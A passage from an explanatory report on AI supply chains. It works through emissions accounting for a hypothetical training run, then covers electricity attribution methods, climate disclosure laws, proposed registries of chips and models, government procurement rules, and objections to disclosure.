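The final run accounted for about half of project emissions for OLMo, 37% for BLOOM and only 4% for Moshi, a speech model that a new lab built from scratch. If the same shares applied to Tarn, its project would have emitted about 20,700, 28,000 or 259,000 tonnes, respectively. The highest figure is unlikely for a developer improving a familiar design. For such designs, Bashir and colleagues estimate that the whole project takes two to three times as much computing time as the final run.

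A failed run produces no model, so a developer has to either assign the run's emissions to the model that eventually worked or leave them out of every model's figure. Experiments that contributed to several models need a separate rule.

The second choice is the unit to divide by. Suppose 9 billion of Tarn's 10 billion requests are short, at 100 tokens each, and the other 1 billion are long, at 4,000 tokens each. Dividing by requests adds 1.04 grams to each. Dividing by tokens adds 0.21 grams to a short request and 8.5 grams to a long one. Tokens track computing more closely than requests do, but they don't exist for images or audio, and 50 tokens of difficult reasoning can take more computing than 500 tokens of simple text. Seconds of chip time would be fairer still but harder to forecast, because Tarn would have to predict how complex its customers' requests will be as well as how many they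 will send.

The third number, the model's lifetime, is unknown when training ends. The models that Bashir and colleagues list stayed in service for roughly 13 to 25 months, and a competitor's release can cause a model to be retired early. Bashir and colleagues estimate that the boundary can change the result about fivefold, the unit 6- to 25-fold and the lifetime twofold. Multiplied together, these differences mean that two defensible figures for the same model could differ by a factor of 60 to 250.

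Under one proposal, developers would first report what they can now: the final training run, the power used by the whole system, public estimates for the hardware and the average emissions of the local grid. They would next add experiments, suppliers' own hardware data and hourly grid data. An industry-wide rule would later settle questions that no company can settle alone, such as how to treat a model built on another company's model.

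For a model's lifetime, they recommend a cautious first estimate, regular corrections and a final calculation when the model is retired. Tarn might begin by expecting 100 billion requests and assign 0.10 grams of emissions to each. If demand was weaker than expected and Tarn lowered its forecast to 50 billion, it would assign 0.21 grams to each later request. If it then retired the model after 40 billion requests, the final figure would be 0.26 grams per request, and Tarn would correct the figures it had already published. Without that last step, developers could keep their figures low by always forecasting many years of heavy use.

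The correction works only if Tarn reveals how many requests it served, a number its competitors would like to know. It doesn't work for an open model, because the developer can't see how much other people use it. Bashir and colleagues suggest estimates based on downloads or surveys, but these could give only a rough order of magnitude.

The paper also calculates how much a per-request figure misses if it leaves out training. Training the model in the example used about 45,000 megawatt-hours, compared with 25,920 for Tarn's model.

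| Training's share of emissions | 10 million requests a day | 100 million | 2.5 billion | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow boundary | 94% | 63% | 6% | 2% |
| With experiments | 99% | 89% | 25% | 8% |

Leaving out training therefore matters little for the most popular chatbots and a great deal for a model that few people use.

### Models built on earlier models

Suppose Tarn released its model openly and 1,000 companies adapted it. If each of them reported the whole training run as part of its own model's footprint, the 10,368 tonnes would be counted as more than 10 million. The run would be missing from every model's figure if each company assumed that someone else was reporting it.

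The international standard for life cycle assessment offers three ways to divide the emissions from a shared process, and Bashir and colleagues find that none fits. Dividing by physical use would require knowing how much each company runs the model. Dividing by revenue would require sales figures that companies won't disclose. The third way is to widen the assessment to cover all the products together, which doesn't help when the adapted models do different jobs.

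They list three possible conventions instead. Tarn could report only the training run, while the other companies reported only their own adaptation and use. Tarn could publish an emissions figure for each download, about 10.4 tonnes if there were exactly 1,000 downloads. Or each company could declare a share and explain how it arrived at that figure. The first is the easiest to check because it requires only one company's records, but it makes an adapted model look much cleaner than one trained from scratch. No industry body has adopted any of them.

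Updates cause a similar problem within one company. If Tarn retrains its model every month, it can treat each version as a new model with its own footprint, or add each retraining to the original total and recalculate. The first option makes the per-request figure jump with each release, while the second requires records that go back to the original training run.

### Location-based and market-based electricity

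The 10,368 tonnes also depend on the choice of a location-based method, which uses the average emissions of the grid that supplied the site. The GHG Protocol's Scope 2 rules also provide for a market-based figure, based on the electricity contracts and certificates a company has bought.

An energy attribute certificate represents one megawatt-hour of electricity from a renewable or nuclear plant. The plant's owner can sell it separately from the electricity. A company that buys and uses the certificate can count a megawatt-hour of its own consumption as having the plant's emissions, usually zero. For consumption without certificates, the company uses the residual mix, which is the average emissions rate of electricity that nobody has claimed. The residual mix is usually dirtier than the grid average because buyers have claimed much of the clean power.

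Suppose the residual mix at Alder's site emits 0.42 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, compared with the grid average of 0.4. The same electricity for the same chips could then give any of these results:

| Method | Emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Location-based | 10,368 |
| Market-based, no certificates | 10,886 |
| Market-based, certificates for half the electricity | 5,443 |
| Market-based, certificates for all of it | 0 |
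| Market-based, solar certificates matched hour by hour | 7,258 |

In the fourth row, Alder could have bought solar certificates to cover electricity that Tarn's chips used at night. The last row applies a stricter rule that counts certificates only for the hours when the panels were producing, here eight hours a day. Tarn's chips ran around the clock, so two thirds of their electricity would remain uncovered.

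Supporters of location-based accounting argue that a certificate doesn't change which plants powered the chips. If the certificate came from a dam that would have operated anyway, buying it may not have reduced emissions. Location-based figures also allow fairer comparisons of where developers train. Supporters of market-based accounting argue that a company that pays for a new wind farm should get credit for it. Akamai's *Navigating the Future of Scope 2* links the present rules to contracts for more than 100 gigawatts of clean energy in the United States. Akamai runs a global network of servers and buys certificates itself. Some of the plants under those contracts might have found other buyers without the rules.

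The location-based figure is also more useful for working out where a data center is, because one can't infer the region from a market-based figure of zero. In *Accounting for Scope 3 Use-Phase Emissions for Software Companies*, written for the business network BSR, Levy and Azim (2026) say that cloud providers may hesitate to share location-based data partly because it can expose how their infrastructure performs.

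### The revision of the Scope 2 rules

The GHG Protocol has proposed rules requiring certificates to match a company's electricity use hour by hour and come from the region where it used the power. Google supports such rules. Mike Nolan of the energy company Schneider Electric said in pv magazine's *Keeping the GHG Protocol an engine of corporate PPA growth* (2026) that hourly data isn't available across the whole United States or worldwide, and that most companies lack the staff to handle it. Schneider Electric also warned that higher costs could discourage the long-term contracts that pay for new plants. Nolan acknowledged that the large technology companies that run most AI data centers have their own energy teams, so his point about staff applies less to them.

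The proposal drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *GHG Protocol uppdaterar planen för nya klimatredovisningsstandarder*. Energy Advice Hub's *GHG Protocol and ISO move closer to a unified carbon accounting standard* reports limited support for hourly matching in its current form. Many respondents asked for a gradual introduction, exemptions or protection for existing contracts, according to Mondaq's *GHG Protocol Announces ISO Partnership To Develop Unified Carbon Accounting Standards* (2026).

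On July 29, 2026, GHG Protocol (2026) announced that it would revise the proposal and consider offering several reporting methods that reflect different views of how buying electricity reduces emissions. It is also merging its corporate standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization. It plans to consult the public on the combined standard in the second quarter of 2027 and publish it in the fourth quarter of 2028. Until then, companies continue to use the 2015 guidance.

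The new standard may separate physical emissions, market-based emissions and the effects of a company's climate projects into different statements. GHG Protocol says companies that want to start early should not subtract one from another. Readers would then see both 10,368 and zero for Tarn's run, and know what each number meant.

Some companies will have to disclose hourly data sooner. Wright (2026) reports in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* that new rules from the Science Based Targets initiative, which approves companies' climate targets, will require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation in each hour.

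### When one tonne appears in several accounts

The emissions from Tarn's training run can appear in a customer's accounts as well as in Alder's Scope 2 and Tarn's Scope 3. A hospital that pays to use Tarn's model could include a share of them in its own Scope 3. This overlap is intended under the GHG Protocol, because each organization can help reduce the emissions. Alder can buy cleaner power, Tarn can train elsewhere, and the hospital can choose another model.

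Adding up the companies' totals to measure the AI industry's emissions double counts the overlap. Double counting also occurs if Alder and Tarn both report the electricity in Scope 2, if Tarn enters it in two of its own Scope 3 categories, or if two companies claim the same certificate.

Scope 3 has 15 categories, and software companies disagree about whether to use Category 1 (purchased goods and services) or Category 11 (use of sold products). Tarn's chatbot, for example, runs on Alder's machines. When customers use it, Tarn could report the electricity those machines consume as part of a service it bought from Alder or as the use of a product it sold.

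According to Levy and Azim, most software companies choose Category 1 for cloud services. These companies argue that they don't control the cloud provider's machines, and that the GHG Protocol designed Category 11 for physical products with a limited life. The opposing argument is that computer makers have to count the electricity their customers use, and that putting a software product's electricity among general purchases hides one of its main sources of emissions.

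The German software company SAP classifies emissions from electricity according to who runs the machines. If a customer runs SAP's software on its own servers, the emissions count as the customer's Scope 2 and SAP's Scope 3, Category 11. If SAP runs the software in its own data center, they count as SAP's Scope 2 and the customer's Category 1. If SAP rents the machines from a cloud provider, it reports the emissions under its own Category 1. Customers and suppliers can reconcile their accounts because each entry has a known counterpart.

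The choice can change the total reported emissions as well as their label. SAP currently counts one year of electricity use for all the systems its customers run, but it plans to count each new system's expected lifetime use in the year it starts running. If Tarn sold a model that customers would run on their own machines for three years, SAP's planned method would count all three years of electricity use in the first year's report.

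### What customers and outsiders can see

Amazon, Google and Microsoft give cloud customers a dashboard that shows their share of Scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions. *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Llopis-Garcia, 2026) reports that none of them broke down AI use by model as of October 2026. Amazon's console shows three services separately and puts the rest under "Other". Google lists two AI products, Vertex AI and the Gemini API. Microsoft's newer tool shows individual cloud resources, and the company will retire its older dashboard in March 2027.

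A developer such as Tarn could get around this by training each model in a separate account, which would give it a figure for each model. Its customers still wouldn't see those figures, because the dashboard belongs to Tarn. According to AWS's *System boundary*, Amazon's figures include buildings, racks and both kinds of electricity accounting, but exclude Amazon's offices and any machines it runs at customers' own sites.

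Software companies told Levy and Azim that cloud providers often report usage in units such as machine-hours instead of electricity. The software companies have to estimate the energy themselves, often without knowing which region the computing ran in.

Outsiders have even less information about the developers. Google and Mistral have published emissions figures for a typical prompt or response, but Google's is a median for one product with no token count, and Mistral's leaves out training. No major provider publishes energy use per token. Google and Microsoft also report company-wide emissions, but Eric Masanet, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Marketplace (*How much is AI contributing to climate change?*, 2026) that most or all tech companies' reports have no separate line for AI. Anthropic had not published a full emissions report as of August 2026, according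 to Yeardley, a scientist at the consultancy Tunley Environmental. Marketplace found no carbon report from OpenAI either.

Customers therefore often estimate emissions from the amount they spent. In Yeardley's example, a British company that spends £10,000 a year on AI multiplies this by an industry average of 0.1177 kilograms per pound and reports 1.18 tonnes. With emissions data from the suppliers' own company reports, the estimate would be 0.63 tonnes for Microsoft's Copilot and 0.51 for Google's Gemini. These amounts are small, but customers use the industry average for any developer that discloses no emissions data.

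Llopis-Garcia calculates that estimates of AI emissions based on spending are 1.7 to 12.3 times as high as those based on physical data. The paper instead estimates emissions from the tokens on a customer's bill. Fifty programmers using AI coding agents for a year would cause 2.1 tonnes of emissions with a mid-sized model or 8.3 tonnes with a frontier one. These figures include final training runs but not experiments. Counting all of a model's development would multiply the mid-sized model's figure by 1.5 to 2.9. Nobody has yet checked the method against metered energy.

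### California's SB 253

California's Senate Bill 253 applies to about 2,500 American companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Their first reports on Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions were due on November 10, 2026. A company that had no such data and wasn't collecting any by December 5, 2024, could send a letter saying so instead, according to WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026). The California Air Resources Board, which administers the law, will make both reports and letters public and aims to post the outcome within 90 days of the deadline, according to Legal 500's *SB 253 Is Official* (2026). Even the largest AI developers' first filings may therefore be letters without emissions figures.

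Scope 3 reports were to follow in 2027, but on November 9 the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one that this requirement probably violates the First Amendment. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), the judges treated Scope 1 and 2 figures as commercial speech, which the government has more freedom to regulate, but found emissions from suppliers and customers too loosely connected to a company's own business to qualify. Judge Bennett, who dissented in part, would have blocked the whole law, reasoning that company-level figures don't become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful.

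The case has returned to a lower court, which must decide whether the rest of the law can stand without the Scope 3 requirement. Further appeals are possible. For now, companies must report Scope 1 and 2 emissions, and the Scope 3 requirement is on hold, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

For AI, the ruling removes the most useful part of the law. All the emissions from Tarn's run are in Tarn's Scope 3, so Tarn could comply without reporting any of them. Alder would include the 10,368 tonnes in its Scope 2 total, where nobody could separate them from the bank's emissions. The law now favors renting, because a developer has to report emissions from the electricity used by data centers it operates, but not by the same capacity when it rents.

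The dispute over categories also matters for the state's 2027 plans. In July, the state proposed starting with five Scope 3 categories, including Category 1 but not Category 11, according to Mondaq's *CARB Previews Next Phase Of SB 253* (2026). A software company that assigned its cloud emissions to Category 11 could have left them out. For Scope 2, the board proposed requiring both location-based and market-based figures under the 2015 guidance, and the ruling doesn't prevent that.

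### The EU's reporting rules

The EU still requires Scope 3 reports, though from fewer companies than before. After the Omnibus I amendments, its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive covers EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in annual turnover. Such a company must report emissions for every significant Scope 3 category if climate change is a material issue for it.

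Revised standards that apply from the 2027 financial year call for companies to report purchased cloud computing and data center services, where applicable, as a separate part of Category 1. Llopis-Garcia puts purchased AI in the same category. No standard yet explains how to calculate the emissions from a bill, and the energy figures that the AI Act requires go to officials rather than customers. A large European company that used Tarn's model would have to estimate its own share of the model's emissions, and its published total could combine them with those of every other cloud service it bought.

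## Proposals for disclosure and registries, and the objections

Developers such as Tarn can still disclose little about their suppliers and emissions. Several proposals would make developers and their suppliers report more, and the table lists four of them.

| Proposal | Who reports | What they report | To whom | When | How someone checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners | Sellers and owners of chips | Serial number, owner and site of each chip | An export-control agency | At each sale or move | Location checks and inspections |
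| Register of models | Developers | Compute, hardware and origin of the data, among other items | The national government | Before release, then twice a year | Fines, and customers who may use only registered models |
| Notice before training | Developers | Dates, planned compute, data, and the cluster's site and owner | The home government, with a shorter public version | Before the run starts | Officials compare the figures with one another |
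| AIBOMs in public purchasing | Government contractors | Models, datasets and other components | The agency that buys the system | At purchase and after each change | Signatures and audits |

### A register of chip owners

CSET's call for a single body to track every AI chip implies a register of chip owners. Governments already keep similar records for other goods, and *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes several. A US database gives medical devices unique identifiers so officials can follow them from factory to disposal. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a national register of products that contain nuclear material and regularly inspects their manufacturers.

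AI chips suit a registry because they are expensive and can sign messages to prove their identity. Nvidia could register each chip with its first buyer, and every later seller could report the new owner and site. If the joint venture that owns Alder's H100s sold 20,000 of them to a company in Malaysia, officials could use the register to see which landmark servers should get a quick reply from those chips. If the replies stopped, inspectors would have a reason to visit.

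Smugglers won't report their own sales, so the register would depend on such checks. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, the Southeast Asian buyer would have remained the registered owner after the servers had gone to China. The Chip Security Act could provide some of the checks for exported chips. A new register would also miss chips already sold unless their owners had to declare them. It would list Alder's investors but not Tarn, which only rents.

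### A register of models

McKernon and colleagues propose that each national government keep a register of frontier models. A developer would file an entry before releasing a model, then confirm or update it twice a year. Most of the entry's eleven items concern the model and its developer, such as the model's size, functions and test results. Three could help identify suppliers: the compute used in training and retraining, general information about the hardware, and the amount, type and provenance of the training data.

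The register would not license models or set standards for them. Governments could fine developers a percentage of their turnover for failing to comply, but McKernon and colleagues rely mainly on customers, who would have to verify that a model was registered before using it. A bank couldn't build a product on Tarn's model until Tarn had filed an entry. The bank would notice if the entry was missing, but it would have no way to check whether what Tarn wrote was true.

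"General information" about hardware might also reveal little. Tarn could report that it used H100s and another type of chip without naming Alder or Birch. Officials would learn about the training run only after it had ended, and would learn nothing about a model that Tarn used only internally.

### Notice before a training run

Under Belfield's (2025) proposal in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, governments could learn of a training run earlier. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their models before and during training, and to share with governments what they couldn't safely publish. Belfield suggests that before a run, the companies report its expected dates and compute, the data, the model's expected abilities, and their plans for testing and security. They would also report the cluster's location, owner,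 main energy source and total computing power. Of the four proposals, this is the only one under which developers would tell officials directly whose machines they planned to use for a particular run.

Officials could check the figures against one another. Tarn's run at Birch took about 6 × 10^26 operations, with the chips running at a third of their peak speed. If Tarn declared the same chips and dates but only 10^26 operations, that would imply the chips ran at less than 6% of their peak speed. Officials could then ask what else the chips were doing. There might be an innocent explanation, since developers can use one cluster for both training and serving customers.

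A 2023 executive order required some reports of this kind in the United States, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in November 2026, would require reports at a later stage. Before releasing a model, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to it and information about its training, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. That information could include suppliers, depending on the regulations the Commerce Department writes.

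### The US government as a buyer

A government can also demand records as a condition of purchase, without regulating anyone else. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US agencies, drafted a contract clause for AI in March 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) did not require an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), but contractors could use one to answer several of its questions.

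The draft would have required contractors to disclose every AI system used in a contract within 30 days of winning it, and to give 30 days' notice before adding a company that provided, operated or licensed one. It would also have banned AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". To comply, a contractor would have needed a complete list of components and their origins. The draft didn't define "AI components", so on a literal reading the ban might have covered even chips that TSMC made in Taiwan.

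After contractors objected, GSA published a softer version on June 17. GSA now asked them to "maximize the use of" American systems and allowed foreign open-source components that posed no risk of foreign control (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). It also assigned separate duties to suppliers that develop a model, those that operate it, those that integrate it into a product and those that provide related services. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June version exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties.

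GSA issued the final clause on September 28, and it took effect on October 19. GSA can use the clause, a temporary departure from its usual regulations, until it completes a formal rule. The clause applies only when an agency buys a system in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into or comes out of that model, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). Contractors have to pass its requirements on only to subcontractors that handle government data.

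Nvidia had argued for this limit. One of its executives wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," as quoted in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The principle makes sense for protecting government data, but it leaves out most of a model's suppliers, such as TSMC and the companies that label training data, because they never see an agency's documents.

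The provisions on foreign origin and control also need not be passed on to models whose developers publish the code and data as well as the weights. This makes some sense, because anyone can inspect how such a model was made. Models whose developers publish only the weights are not exempt.

Under GSA's final clause, contractors must use "best efforts" to vet their subcontractors and must disclose whether a model has been modified for a foreign government, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. They can support their vetting with subcontractors' attestations and existing audits, according to The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). None of these accounts mentions an AI bill of materials (AIBOM). An agency may therefore learn which companies handle its data without learning whose chips or datasets were used to build the model.

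### The bills in Congress and the White House accord

Three bills before Congress would create a regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Published descriptions of them mention no requirement to name suppliers of compute, chips or data.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Developers would publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also set up evaluations, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's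 *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A regulator with these powers might ask about suppliers but would not have to.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft that would have reduced what outsiders can learn by overriding, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the draft, named California's AB 2013 among the laws affected. In November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would let stronger state laws stand, but the bill's text had not been published by November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

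AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord is voluntary, as Tam explains in *United States*, and accounts of it focus on safety controls. The administration has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, who could in principle examine supply contracts, though nothing in those accounts suggests that they must.

Climate bills focus more on the data centers that house the hardware. The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act would require operators of AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report their environmental impacts to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. The agency would publish the reports without confidential commercial information and could penalize an operator whose report was six months late, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting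 From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). At a peak PUE of 1.4, a 50-megawatt site could power about 25,000 H100s. The reports would therefore cover many sites that are hard to find from satellite images, but Alder wouldn't have to report how much of its electricity Tarn used.

A separate Senate bill would make data centers disclose their emissions, energy use and water use, and would tie tax benefits to efficiency standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

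### The main objections

Companies object most often that disclosure would expose trade secrets. NetChoice, an industry group, made this complaint about the audits and data sharing in the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The objection is strongest for the names of data suppliers, as in xAI's lawsuit. In reply, Belfield proposes giving sensitive details to governments and publishing less. This answers much of the objection, since an export-control office doesn't compete with Tarn. Tarn would still have to trust the office to prevent leaks. Secrecy also hurts competition. A new company can't approach a supplier it has never heard of, and developers have begun to sign exclusive data deals.

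Publishing the site of a training run might help spies or saboteurs. Belfield replies that such sites will become obvious anyway, because a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for frontier training. That reply is too strong, because Anthropic moves work among its chips, so even a very large building may not be training a model at a given time. Disclosure could tell an attacker which building was training a model, and when, which satellite images don't show. Belfield's fallback of telling only the home government is better. A list of critical dependencies, such as the only plant that makes a certain part, calls for the same caution.

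Reporting costs a frontier developer little compared with training, and Belfield points out that the company already holds nearly all the information. Thresholds can exempt smaller companies. AI21 Labs' earlier model, for example, used less than 1% of the compute in the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

Purchasing rules are harder on small suppliers because they pass duties down the supply chain. PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, said the duties that the June draft placed on developers of open-weight models were unworkable. These developers may have no government contract and may not know that anyone is using their models for federal work. GSA solved much of this problem by covering only subcontractors that handle government data, but it learns less about the model's origins as a result.

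Naming data sources can also lead to lawsuits. Shen, Liu and colleagues argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) that a developer might rationally break a disclosure law to avoid a larger copyright claim. They expect California to enforce AB 2013 through its unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors was 600,000 times that maximum.

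Supporters of disclosure usually reply that the law shouldn't help a company hide evidence of wrongdoing, and that a developer with a good defense can still win after its sources become known, as Meta did. But winning takes years of litigation. Confidential disclosure to a regulator would reduce the developer's risk, but it wouldn't inform authors. A legislature has to decide whether to help authors bring claims, because any disclosure that helps them also increases developers' legal exposure.

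A developer can also use boilerplate to comply with a disclosure law. OpenAI's filing under AB 2013 mentions "data that we partner with third parties to access" without naming the third parties. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to Gemini, and said its datasets "may include" copyrighted material. Anthropic's filing gives more detail, but Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three is specific enough to protect copyright or personal data.

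The law is partly to blame. California's legislators first asked for "a description" of the data, then changed it to "a high-level summary" after companies raised concerns about feasibility and trade secrets. They also changed the bill to allow general ranges for the number of data points. A standard form with required fields, like the EU's, would make evasive answers easier to spot.

### Does disclosure achieve its aims?

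Shen and colleagues make a broader case against current policy. Their team includes Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman, who also work on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, so the criticism comes partly from people who have spent years asking developers to disclose more. The team identifies three "fallacies" that each leave a gap between what a law is meant to achieve and what it achieves.

The specification gap arises when a law requires information that can't serve the law's purpose. An author who learns that a dataset contains copyrighted books still doesn't know whether it contains theirs. To find out, they would need what the paper calls membership access, the ability to submit a work and get a yes or no. No current policy requires this. Similarly, an auditor who wants to know whether the data represents the population needs a large random sample or the whole dataset rather than a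 description.

This is the paper's strongest argument, but the flood article shows that membership access has problems too. If the reporter submitted the original text and Tarn had trained on a newspaper's shortened version, an exact search would find no match. A looser search would find the article, but someone would have to decide how similar two texts must be to count as a match. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and call for better definitions of membership.

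Their scale also runs from descriptions of data to full access. For tracing, the names of suppliers are often more useful than full access, though they can look like a weak form of disclosure on that scale. An investigator with a list of Tarn's data vendors would know whom to ask, but might not be able to tell from a complete copy of the data who had sold it.

The enforcement gap arises when nobody makes companies comply or checks what they disclose. Shen and colleagues' main example is food labels, a common model for AI disclosure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found in 1994 that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet federal agencies later stopped random checks. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Agencies with few AI experts would probably find it harder to check claims about trillions of tokens.

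The AI Act provides for stronger enforcement than AB 2013, since it names an enforcer and allows large fines. But California's experience only partly supports the fear that developers would ignore a weakly enforced law, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all posted some disclosure. The greater problem so far is that vague answers may satisfy the California law.

Even useful and true disclosures may change nothing, a problem called the impact gap. Consumers rarely read long documents, and if every good model was trained on copyrighted news, they can't choose one that wasn't. Companies can also adapt in unhelpful ways. After the US began to require labels for sesame, food companies listed it as an ingredient more often, since they were less likely to be punished for reporting too much than too little. Google's statement that its data "may include" copyrighted material offers similar safety.

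This argument is convincing for consumers but weaker for other readers. Business customers may reward openness, as the transparency index suggests. An export-control official can use a disclosure to refuse a license, and a climate accountant can use one to replace an estimate with a measurement, even if the public never reads it. Shen and colleagues themselves recommend designing disclosures for intermediaries who can analyze them, such as journalists, researchers and private litigants.

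### Public summaries with confidential detail

Many of these difficulties point toward a two-part report: a summary for the public and a fuller file for an auditor or regulator. Belfield would have developers tell the public whether their security meets their commitments, and tell their government exactly what measures they take. Tarn could divide its information about suppliers in the same way:

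| Subject | Public summary | Confidential file |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | About 6 × 10^26 operations on rented chips | Contract and invoices from Birch, with the number of chips |
| Site | Country and electricity grid | Address, capacity and security measures |
| Data | Kinds and amounts, and the main public datasets | Licensors, vendors and a list of files with their hashes |
| Emissions | Total, with the method used | Meter readings and hardware footprints |

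The auditor would compare the two columns, trace a sample of entries to the original records and publish a signed opinion on whether the summary was accurate. This would give outsiders a reason to trust a general statement they can't check. An auditor could also search Tarn's data for the reporter's article and report only whether some version was there. Authors would get most of what membership access is meant to provide without the dataset being opened to competitors, though a match could still lead to a lawsuit.

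The EU already divides its disclosures this way, but officials see the confidential file only if they ask for it. Without routine checks, a two-part system could keep information from the public while nobody reads the confidential half. Shen and colleagues recommend giving one agency clear responsibility and enough money, with penalties in proportion to the violation. An auditor would also need the right to choose which records to examine, since Tarn could otherwise show only the contracts it preferred.

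### What an international agreement would need

Governments that agreed to limit training runs would each want proof that the others were complying. McKernon and colleagues want national registers to follow international standards, which would let officials share information across borders. But a register lists only what someone has declared, so inspectors would also need to know how many chips were missing from it.

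Current evidence isn't enough to determine that number. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate for chips smuggled into China differ by about 1.3 million H100e, which is more than 11 times the capacity that Tarn used at Birch. A country with that many undeclared chips could carry out several such runs without using any declared ones.

New chips would be easier to count because few companies make advanced wafers and high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could compare the output of those companies' plants with the entries in the registers. They would need China's cooperation to do the same for Huawei's chips.

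Inspectors would then have to know what the declared chips were doing. To verify a limit on compute, they could check when each large job ran and how many operations it used, without seeing any training data. They would need to know about the data if the agreement restricted its content, for example by banning biological sequences that might help a model design dangerous organisms.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests running agreed code on secure chips, which could let inspectors check for forbidden data without copying the rest. The board doubts that this would stop every government. That concern matters more here than in a commercial audit, because a state has the money to attack the hardware and a strong reason to do it. Inspectors would therefore also need access to buildings and staff.

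### The least disclosure for each purpose

Different readers need different facts, and few need all of them. The table lists the smallest disclosure that could serve each purpose, assuming someone verifies the disclosure.

| Purpose | Least disclosure that would serve it | Who has to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Export control | Owner, operator and site of each advanced chip after every sale, and the ultimate users of large clusters | Export-control officials |
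| Copyright | Whether any version of a given work was in the training data, and under what license | The rightsholder, through an auditor with access to the data |
| Climate | Electricity used for the run and experiments, the local grid, and the type, number and hours of chips | Customers and the public |
| Safety | Planned dates, operations and clusters before training, including runs split between providers, and any dangerous kinds of data | The home government |
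| Procurement | The model, its parent models and known datasets, the companies that host it, and notice of changes | The agency that buys the system |
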